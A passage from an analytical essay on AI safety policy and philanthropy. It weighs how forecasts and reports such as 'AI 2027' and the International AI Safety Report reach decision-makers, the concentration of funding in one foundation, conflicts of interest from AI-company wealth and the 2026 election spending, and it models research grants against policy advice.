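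The chart fits on one slide, and it is easy to believe because anyone can check it against the next model. It is also easy to misread. A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of the one-hour tasks, and those tasks are tidier than most jobs, so it cannot necessarily replace an hour of anybody's work. The horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

Other forecasters have clearly used METR's chart. "AI 2027" extrapolated its trend to estimate when AI could automate coding, so Vance read an argument that partly depended on the chart, even if he never saw the chart itself. But nobody appears to have traced a law, or a company's decision to delay a model, to the chart. METR's reviews of companies' risk reports have had clearer effects, probably because each concerned a particular claim that a company had to defend. The chart is more likely to influence decisions indirectly,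 by changing how soon people expect powerful AI and therefore which other proposals they take seriously.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* avoids much of the problem of reaching decision-makers because governments commissioned it, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, and ministers from Britain and India contributed forewords.

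The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, which risks are supported by evidence, and how well the available safeguards work. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to support the same document, but officials have to look elsewhere for advice on which policies to adopt.

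In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls the first edition the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. He argues that AI still lacks an established body to work out what its scientists agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate scientists. Bommasani contributed to the 2026 edition, so he is not a neutral judge of the series.

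The American government received the first edition of the International AI Safety Report poorly. The report came out in January 2025 for the Paris summit, where Vice President Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The report is unlikely to prepare the American government to act if that government has stopped taking part.

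The report also becomes outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of the year, that estimate badly understated what the best models could do. The team's shorter updates between editions help, but a report that needs so many reviewers will always lag behind the technology.

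There is good evidence that governments wanted the report and ministers endorsed it, but much less evidence that it changed a decision. It may have saved officials from commissioning their own reviews, or made it harder for them to deny that the risks exist. To find out, a researcher would have to search laws, consultation papers and internal advice for passages that draw on the report, and ask the people who wrote those passages what they would have used instead.

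| Publication | Known readers or users | Action it proposes | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" | Vance, by his own account | None | None public |
| METR's chart | Forecasters, including the "AI 2027" team | None | None traced |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments that commissioned it and chose its advisers | None, by design | None traced |

### Writing for a few readers or for everyone

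In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was already interested. He asked for a permanent contact between the government and physicists, a supply of uranium ore and faster research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, took the letter to the White House in October, and Roosevelt set up a committee within days. But the committee first received only $6,000, and the full-scale American bomb programme began only after a British report in 1941 convinced officials that a bomb would work.

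A letter like this can address the exact decision its reader faces and use facts that the writer couldn't publish. But it depends on one person's interest. If Roosevelt had been distracted that day, nobody outside the room would have known to ask him about the warning.

RAND recently published a long paper on American strategy for superintelligence, written for a similarly narrow readership and summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Because so much is unknown, RAND recommends spending now to keep options open, including on AI safety, technology for verifying agreements and emergency plans. Departments already know how to budget for these, so the paper has a better chance of adoption than most. Clark's newsletter also brought it to many readers outside government.

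A public text reaches politicians less directly, through journalists who report it and voters who worry about it. In *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, all at once. A text that makes the public more anxious therefore adds to the pressure on policymakers, even if none of them reads it. The warnings of September 2026 spread this way, from social media to Congress within three days.

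Publishing also lets critics find mistakes that a private reader might miss, and the work can still have an effect if one reader ignores it. But the writer loses control over what readers conclude. A worried voter may want a ban on superintelligence, protection for jobs or a boycott of chatbots, and a politician can respond to whichever is easiest. "AI 2027" reached Vance partly because it was public, so writing for the public and writing for decision-makers need not compete. A group could publish a scenario and send a two-page note on what to do about it to the few people who can act.

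### Warnings that encourage a race

Einstein's letter worked partly because Roosevelt feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany never came close, and Einstein later regretted signing. Critics of vivid AI warnings worry that officials who learn that superintelligence could dominate the world may likewise decide that their own country has to build it first.

Vance's worry about China fits this pattern. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can dismiss any slowdown as dangerous. RAND's paper also pairs human survival with American geopolitical advantage. This makes its safety proposals easier for officials to accept, but officials could fund the pursuit of advantage and neglect safety.

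The United States was already racing for AI dominance before "AI 2027" was published. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that one of Trump's first acts on returning to office was an order to sustain American dominance in AI, and that Vance promised in Paris to keep American technology the world's "gold standard". The scenario's argument against racing is that the winner may lose control of its own AI, which would make coming first worthless.

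That answer is partly right, but an invented example shows why it may not be enough. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if only the rival builds superintelligence, 12% if both race and 3% if both keep an agreement to go slowly. The two sides are equally likely to come first unless one holds back alone. If both race, the expected value for each is 0.88 × 50 − 0.12 × 1,000, or −76.

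| | Reader believes these risks | Reader thinks each risk is a tenth as large | Reader believes the risks and thinks winning is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back alone | −100 | −10 | −100 |
| Race | −76 | +37 | +320 |
| Agreement that both keep | +19 | +47 | +455 |
| Agreement beats racing if the chance of cheating is below | 80% | 17% | 24% |

The last row assumes that if the rival cheats, the result is the same as holding back alone. None of the three readers would hold back alone. But a reader who believes the warning should accept an agreement even if the rival will probably cheat, while one who doubts it should accept only if the rival is almost certain to comply. Fear of the technology can therefore make a deal much more attractive. The critics' point is that most of this gain disappears if the same text also convinces the reader that winning is worth ten times as much.

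No experiment has tested which belief real officials take away from such texts. The belief probably depends on the text, and a writer can influence it by spending fewer pages on how powerful the winner would become and more on how both sides could detect cheating. Vance doubted that China would stop, so a convincing account of verification would have answered him better than a more frightening story. The supplements to *AI 2040* attempt to give such an account, and RAND wants the government to pay for verification technology. An agreement would also be easier if both governments accepted the same evidence about the danger, which is a good reason to try to bring the United States back into the *International AI Safety Report*.

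## Dependence on AI money and political opposition

An official who dislikes the conclusion of a paper on AI risk can ask who paid for it. The funder is usually Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In future, the funders will more often be people who became rich by building AI. The source of funding doesn't make a paper wrong, but it gives the official an excuse to stop reading and affects which papers get written.

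### One foundation's share

The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient gave about 73% of the field's money in 2025 and will give about 56% in 2026. Its share is falling because other funders are growing even faster.

Open Philanthropy conceded in October 2025, shortly before it took its present name, that providing such a large share of the field's funding leaves the field exposed to its blind spots. It had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was still catching up. In the meantime, the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of that research. When one foundation supplies three-quarters of the money, its delay in changing its mind holds back most of the field, whereas the same delay by one of a dozen equal funders would hardly matter.

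Good Ventures also declines some projects that Coefficient's staff think outstanding, including some from conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. Its rejections matter more than a small funder's because a group it turned down in 2025 had to compete for the remaining $150 million or so in funding. As a result, the field has fewer allies in the party that holds the White House.

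Coefficient could not fix this just by approving the grants. It points out that right-of-centre groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. A Republican senator may discount a briefing once an aide finds out that a donor to Democrats paid for it, whereas the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who funded it.

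Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. For such a group, each dollar from another donor can allow it to accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. If every organisation had kept to this limit in 2025, Coefficient could have given only about $150 million, the amount that everyone else gave, leaving $250 million unspent. On the figures expected for 2026, the limit would hold back only about $200 million of its $1 billion.

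Concentration of funding therefore harms targeted influence more than broad grantmaking. Coefficient can correct even a serious blind spot in its research funding by hiring someone who knows the neglected subject, but hiring cannot solve the problem when people object to Coefficient itself as the donor.

### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The forecast comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, as Stan reported in September. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

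Some of the pledges are already public. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares, worth perhaps $70 billion, to a new body called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own equity. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. But AFP notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and counts AI safety among its main causes. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, more than all its funders combined expect to give in 2026.

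This would make the field much less dependent on Coefficient, but the new donors' wealth would mostly be tied to AI companies. Some existing donors also have money in AI. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of its stake in OpenAI. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' value. A crash in AI shares would then cut the evaluators' budgets just as struggling companies were most tempted to save money on safety.

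The Public Benefit Fund's stake in Anthropic also creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a new law delayed the release of powerful models and lowered Anthropic's value by 10%. If the fund still held all its shares, it would lose about $7 billion, more than twelve times what the whole field received in 2025. The fund's managers might support the law anyway, but a think tank hoping for a grant would know about the potential loss and might decide to study something else.

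Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement as a whole has grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. These two complaints are separate, because owning shares in AI companies doesn't determine whether someone wants AI to inherit the future.

Coefficient's closeness to AI executives is easy to document, but it is harder to show that it has changed a grant. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes Coefficient as having close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation for years and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. If these ties do affect grants, the most likely damage would be that some proposals, such as a campaign to ban superintelligence,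 never get funded, and a funder can always find other reasons to reject those. A researcher with access to the applications could check whether proposals that threaten AI companies' profits are funded less often than others that reviewers scored equally highly.

Defenders of this money reply that these donors understand the danger better than most people and often came to AI because of it. Tallinn, for example, funded research on extinction risk years before he invested in Anthropic. Defenders also argue that some donors act against their apparent interests. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for binding rules on companies like itself, though a large company can afford to comply with rules that would cripple a small one.

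The other reply is that AI safety organisations have few other sources of funding. Philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy. If organisations had refused money from anyone who had ever invested in an AI company, they would have gone without most of the field's funding in 2025, and the field would lack many of the researchers and tests that money paid for.

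Both replies are convincing for research that others can check. They are less convincing for outside evaluators and policy groups, which rely mainly on readers believing they are independent. A shareholder who knows the danger well is still not a neutral judge of how much a company should spend to avoid it. So this problem also affects targeted influence more than broad grantmaking.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose safeguards for a new international body that would watch for AI systems escaping human control. They estimate that it would cost about $50 million over the first two to three years and want philanthropists to provide most of the money. The body would limit the share of its funding that could come from any one funder or region. They also warn that company money passed through a donor-advised fund or another foundation would still leave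 the body dependent on the company "at one remove", and that a body running on a company's computers is badly placed to assess that company.

Donors could also take the simpler step of selling their AI shares soon after a listing. A fund that did so would no longer lose money if regulation lowered the share price, and its grantees would no longer have to worry about that price. But the fund would give up any later gains, which would be hard for a donor who expects AI companies to become far more valuable.

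### Attacks from both sides

In October 2023, after Politico reported on the Horizon fellows and RAND, Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) criticised the effective altruism movement from the left, accusing it of creating policies that favoured Silicon Valley. The Trump administration now accuses the movement of holding Silicon Valley back. The two accusations are unlikely both to be right about the policy, but both draw on the fact that a few rich donors pay for so much of the advice.

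In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt smaller companies. The attacks widened in September 2026, after the warnings that alarmed Congress. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous. Michael is also setting up AI incident reporting for the White House task force, so groups with effective altruist funding may have to take their advice to an official who considers their donors dangerous.

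Forlini reports that the administration fears losing ground to China and upsetting a stock market that AI shares have lifted, and that attacking the movement is a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The movement is an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left and three-quarters were white. The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini says that anti-AI feeling has grown since the campaign began, although the warnings that provoked the campaign would have raised it anyway.

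Critics of the movement's funding can also cite a total of $2.879 billion, from a map of its AI funding published by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. The total must cover more than one year, since the field received about $550 million in 2025 and expects about $1.8 billion in 2026. It also combines student stipends and laboratory tests with campaigns for bills. Of the roughly $400 million that Coefficient gave in 2025, $351 million went to technical safety, security and field-building, leaving about an eighth for everything else, including policy. The total therefore shows that the donors are rich and committed, but not how much they have spent on changing the law.

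The underlying complaint is that voters never chose these donors, and correcting the number would not answer it. But the attacks have not stopped the policies the donors favour. The same White House told AI companies to hire outside auditors by the end of December. METR and Redwood, two of the best-known groups doing this kind of work, are partly funded by such donations.

Political attacks hurt targeted influence far more than research. A scientist with a Coefficient grant can keep working no matter what the Pentagon posts, unless the work needs government money or data. But an adviser needs the official to keep listening, and a Republican official who takes advice from an effective altruist may now have to justify doing so to colleagues.

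### The 2026 election

The fight moved into elections in August 2025, when technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited money for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million.

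By April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million on the election and had a little over $20 million left. Pledges that never arrived and money that went to affiliated non-profits may explain some of the gap. Leading the Future received no donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a second $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI's staff.

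Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency fund manager in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after the announcement because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. Others did the same, and the side that wanted regulation ended up spending more. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) puts the totals at $44.4 million for regulation and $27.9 million against. Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, shows a combined total of $79 million across 68 seats.

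| Network | Main source of money | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors, the Brockmans | Lost its three main competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

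The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The two groups had therefore spent about $23 million on a contest between two supporters of regulation. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

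The November results look better for the safety side than they are. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim eleven wins out of eleven, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they defeated ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Party affiliation explains that result, and most of the others, better than AI money does.

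Win rates are also a poor guide because a committee that wants to look powerful can give small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main committee had a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

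In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though much of this concern was about electricity bills and land. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records of promoting AI. This means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, and the average Republican in Congress leans towards promoting data centres by Newsweek's own ratings. A new member elected because of anger over a data centre may have no view about the risk of losing control of AI.

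Spending on elections is a form of targeted influence because it helps decide who the decision-makers will be. In 2026 it probably did the most good through deterrence. White argues that a political action committee's power in Congress depends on members' fear of it, and members can more easily vote for an AI law after watching Leading the Future lose.

But the victory was lopsided. Leading the Future points out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Republican support, but most of the Republicans whom Public First backed are not going to Congress. If the remaining Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, future briefings will be harder to arrange. The Center for AI Policy had courted both parties for this reason. The problem mostly doesn't affect research grants, partly because a 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates.

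### When one optimist is enough

More funders would reduce the dependence on Coefficient, but would also make it more likely that one of them funds a harmful project. If many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic person will take it, even if most of the others judge it harmful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. The group will act too often even if everyone has good intentions and equally good judgement, because the action depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the typical one.

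Suppose a project would do one unit of harm, and each funder's estimate of its value is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single funder then has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good project. If *n* funders judge independently and any of them can pay for it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.84<sup>*n*</sup>

The table compares this with the chance that an equally good project, worth one unit of benefit, gets its money.

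| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99% |
| Any one of ten | 82% | over 99% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 97% |

A field with one dominant funder resembles the top row. The drawback of this concentration is that the field misses about one good project in six, but it also stops most of the bad ones. Ten independent funders miss almost no good projects but fund most of the harmful ones. A majority vote does well on both counts, so Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to what the group would decide.

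But voting is slow, and the example assumes that good projects do as much good as bad ones do harm. If the best projects do a hundred times as much good as the worst do harm, a funder should accept the unilateralist's curse. Most AI safety grants have far more potential for good than for harm. A disappointing doctoral thesis, for example, harms nobody, so one enthusiastic regrantor can safely fund it.

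The curse matters for the few grants that could do serious damage, such as a study of how AI models could help someone build a pathogen, or seed money for a company that intends to build safer but more powerful AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method is also riskiest for these grants, because its recommenders take turns, which lets one keen recommender fund a project that the others think worthless. A broad programme could still let one recommender approve ordinary grants, but require a majority for grants whose effects cannot be undone.

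A wide programme also increases the number of people who can act on their own. Fifty funded groups may all find the same dangerous result, and it becomes public if even one of them publishes it. The funder can reduce this risk by writing publication rules into the grants, but it cannot control what people do after the grants end.

The curse applies to advisers too, even though one person has only a 16% chance of error in the example, because a minister has many possible advisers and hears a bad idea from whichever of them likes it most. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of several people who could have introduced DeepMind's founders to a rich investor, and it took only one introduction. The minister can still reject the adviser's idea, a check that a regrantor doesn't face, though the minister usually knows less about the subject than the adviser.

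The curse therefore affects broad grantmaking more often, because grantmaking involves so many separate decisions. It can do more harm through an adviser, because a funder can decline to renew a bad grant, but nobody can take back the idea that superintelligence might be a weapon once a government has heard it.

Before proposing something unusual, an adviser should find out whether others in the same position have considered it and kept quiet. Suppose that good and harmful ideas are equally common and the adviser thinks this one is good. If nobody else has considered it, there is an 84% chance that it is good. If four others independently rejected it, the chance is below 1%. But if those four all learned their views from the same courses, funded by the same foundation, their rejections may count as only one, which would put the chance at about 50%.

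## Comparing what the next dollar buys

To compare spending the next $1 million on research with spending it on advice, a donor needs to measure both in the same unit. Papers, signatures, audits and election results are all measured differently. The simple model in this section uses one such common unit, the amount by which the money lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Its inputs are illustrative guesses, so it is more useful for showing which guesses matter than for choosing between research and advice.

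### Grants with diminishing returns

Grant money buys less as a field grows, because funders usually pay for the best projects first. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that each doubling of spending adds about the same benefit in areas with many separate, one-off problems. Nobody knows in advance how hard a problem is, so a solution may be as likely to turn up between $1 million and $2 million of spending as between $100 million and $200 million. He found support for this pattern in data on drug approvals and in the history of research.

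For grants, the pattern can take this form:

R(x) = k ln(1 + x ÷ x<sub>0</sub>)

R is the reduction in risk after donors have spent x dollars, and k sets the size of the effect. The next dollar reduces risk by k ÷ (x<sub>0</sub> + x), so when spending reaches x<sub>0</sub>, a dollar reduces risk half as much as the first.

Suppose donors have spent $1 billion on grants so far, x<sub>0</sub> is $50 million, and the grants have lowered the risk by 1 percentage point in total. Then k is 0.01 ÷ ln 21, or about 0.0033, and the next $1 million lowers the risk by about 3.1 in a million. The average $1 million spent so far lowered it by 10 in a million, and the first $1 million by 65 in a million. A donor who relies on the average record of past grants would overestimate the effect of the next $1 million about threefold.

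*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an earlier model of the same kind, counted people instead of dollars. It assumed that a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. With about 350 people in the field, one more career would cut the risk by 49 in a million. With 3,000 people, the middle of Kidd's range for the field's present size, logarithmic returns would lower that figure to about 6 in a million. If a career costs $2 million, each $1 million would cut the risk by about 3 in a million. The agreement with the first example is a coincidence, since both totals are guesses.

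### Advice as a chain of chances

Advice has to succeed at several steps in a row, so its value is a product:

chance of access × chance that the advice changes the decision × chance that the decision lasts × fall in risk if it does − expected harm

Suppose $1 million pays a small team to advise officials who are writing a safety rule. The team has a 50% chance of getting access, a 2% chance of changing the rule if it does, and a 20% chance that the change lasts. A better rule would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Ignoring any harm the team might do, its work lowers the risk by 2 in a million, which is less than the grants would. But advice would match the grants if its chance of changing the rule were about 3%. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance, so this example doesn't show which option is better.

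The risk of doing harm could easily change the result of this comparison. The team has a 1-in-500 chance of a lasting success. The same chance of doing equally large and lasting damage, for example by convincing a government that it must win the race to superintelligence, would cancel the expected benefit.

### Which guesses matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

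| Input | Example | Range | Fall in risk from the next $1 million (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants: fall in risk so far | 1 point | 0.1–5 points | 0.3–16 |
| Grants: money spent so far, on the same curve | $1 billion | $0.5–3 billion | 6.0–1.1 |
| Grants: x<sub>0</sub>, with the total effect held at 1 point | $50 million | $10–200 million | 2.1–4.7 |
| Advice: chance of access | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.4–3.6 |
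| Advice: chance of changing the decision | 0.02 | 0.001–0.2 | 0.1–20 |
| Advice: chance that the decision lasts | 0.2 | 0.05–0.8 | 0.5–8 |
| Advice: fall in risk if it lasts | 0.001 | 0.0001–0.01 | 0.2–20 |

A twentyfold change in x<sub>0</sub> only about doubles the result, so the exact curve is not worth arguing over. The result depends far more on how much grants have helped so far, how often advice changes a decision and how much that decision matters, none of which anyone has measured for AI.

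Greenblatt's guesses in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) give some sense of how much decisions matter. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, in which the world tries hardest, and at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes Plan A as a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. It gives Greenblatt's figure for Plan D, roughly today's world, as 45%, and notes that he has since raised his Plan A estimate to about 19%.

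By the newer figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 26 percentage points. A decision that took the world a tenth of the way would cut it by 2.6 points, and with a 2% chance of changing that decision, the advising effort would cut the risk by an expected 52 in a million. But an enforceable treaty is much harder to get than a better safety rule. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected cut would be only about 0.3 in a million. The decisions that matter most are usually the hardest to change, and changing one input at a time hides this link.

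The amount already spent is easier to estimate, and it is rising fast. On the example's curve, another $590 million in spending would reduce the benefit of further grants to 2 in a million, the same as for advice. The field expects to receive that much about every four months in 2026.

Spending on influence has diminishing returns too. Cotton-Barratt applied his law to lobbying for a range of related policies as well as to research. Suppose donors have already spent $100 million on influence, x<sub>0</sub> is again $50 million, and the chance of changing a decision is an optimistic 10%. The next $1 million of influence is then worth 10 in a million, three times as much as grants. But after only about $330 million more, another dollar of influence is worth no more than a dollar of grants. From then on, the best split gives influence about 31% of each new dollar. So even someone who is very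 hopeful about influence should want most of a large new fortune to go to grants.

### Time, people and readiness

The model does not account for when each strategy pays off. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI becomes too powerful for either strategy to help. A grant that takes four years to produce results then keeps 66% of its value, while advice that works within a year keeps 90%. The estimate for grants falls to 2.1 in a million and the estimate for advice to 1.8 in a million. The two would be equal if the yearly chance were about 14%. At the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median guess was a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2033. That works out at about 9% a year, which still slightly favours grants.

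AI may also change the price of research. The CeSIA essay argues that AI will speed up research but not agreement between people, making persuasion more of a bottleneck. The model suggests that research grants would instead become more valuable at first. If AI made new research ten times cheaper, the next $1 million of grants would buy ten times as much of it and be worth 31 in a million. That advantage would wear off after about $950 million of further spending, as the easiest remaining problems ran out. Persuasion might then be the better buy, but a funder should fund the cheaper research first.

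The comparison changes when it is made per working hour instead of per dollar. By Muehlhauser's lower estimate, a new grantmaker directs $30 million in the first year, which is worth 94 in a million in the model. Most of that money would otherwise be granted a year later, so the grantmaker deserves credit only for avoiding the delay. If a year's delay loses a tenth of the value, that credit is about 9 in a million, more than four times the value of the whole advising team. To match it, the team would need a 9% chance of changing the decision. A former aide whom a senator already trusts might have such a chance, but few people like that exist, and a second $1 million would probably hire someone with fewer contacts.

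A small amount of advice may also have almost no effect. The CeSIA essay cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. It predicts that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff would achieve even less, and argues that funders should stop treating a second group with the same message as a waste. It estimates that the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers need convincing. Meeting 1,000 of them ten times each would take about 250 years of staff time at the rate ControlAI managed in Britain, or $50 million at $200,000 a year. Donors could afford that, but getting the meetings would be harder because these policymakers are busier than the average member of the House of Lords.

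A team that achieves little in a quiet year may still be worth keeping for the next political opening. Suppose a team costs $1 million a year, each year has a 20% chance of an opening, and an opening raises the team's chance of changing a decision from 2% to 20%. The chance of at least one opening over three years is 49%. The team's work during that opening alone would reduce catastrophic risk by 3.3 in a million per million dollars spent, slightly more than grants would.

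The Center for AI Policy had already closed when Congress panicked about AI, but staying open doesn't guarantee success. CeSIA's head admits that his team was too slow when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in 2026. In meetings afterwards, officials took cyberattacks more seriously, but they often suspected Anthropic of hype, and few became worried about losing control of AI. In September, Congress did worry about losing control of AI, but it still passed nothing. Assuming a tenfold rise in the chance of success may therefore be too generous.

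Finally, the model adds the effects of grants and advice together, but they partly multiply, because research is worth more when more people take it to decision-makers. CeSIA's head, for example, uses one study of misbehaving AI models in all his presentations to policymakers. Suppose a new $1 million study of this kind raises the chance of changing a decision from 2% to 2.5% for every advising team that uses it. The study is then worth 10 in a million if twenty teams use it, but only 1 in a million if two do.

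### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe argued for more advocates on the grounds that the value of policy work is roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so excellent ideas achieve nothing if nobody promotes them. In May 2025 he counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out technical safety researchers, government staff and his own group.

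If quality grows in proportion to the number of researchers and power in proportion to the number of advocates, the best split of 259 people is half and half. Moving about 73 researchers into advocacy would raise the product of quality and power by 48%. If research has diminishing returns and advocacy does not, the best mix has even more advocates. With a logarithmic curve that starts to flatten at ten researchers, it has about 2.4 advocates per researcher. If advocacy has the same diminishing returns, the best split is again half and half. These ratios roughly match the CeSIA essay's proposal of one to three advocates per researcher.

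The weak assumption is that a researcher can become a useful advocate. Green-Lowe thinks a few months of practice is enough, and García Martínez says colleagues with technical backgrounds do well at ControlAI, though she would not emphasize the ratio itself much. But the outside lobbyists in the state-legislature experiments had no detectable effect. If advocates are generally that ineffective, the best ratio within policy work stays the same, but all policy work, including research, is worth less. A donor might then do better to fund technical research that AI companies can use without being forced to.

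A head count also leaves out the opposition. García Martínez quotes figures from Green-Lowe showing that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, over five times the count for the other side. Most of these lobbyists would have had jobs anyway, because the companies also lobby on copyright, electricity and privacy, but they can start work on an AI safety bill as soon as one appears. This opposition makes each safety advocate less likely to win, and probably makes the first few more necessary.

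Still, the shift Green-Lowe wants is cheap. At $200,000 a person, 73 more advocates would cost about $15 million a year, less than 1% of what the field expects to receive in 2026. Funders could pay for them without taking researchers away from research, and find out whether the advocates get results.

### Money that brings no tax deduction

Supporters of giving to 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby freely, also argue that money for these groups is scarcer than money for 501(c)(3) research. Many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily give to a 501(c)(4), and large funders worry about their reputations. Supporters point out that AI companies spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000, and conclude that individual donors, who face fewer restrictions, should fill the gap.

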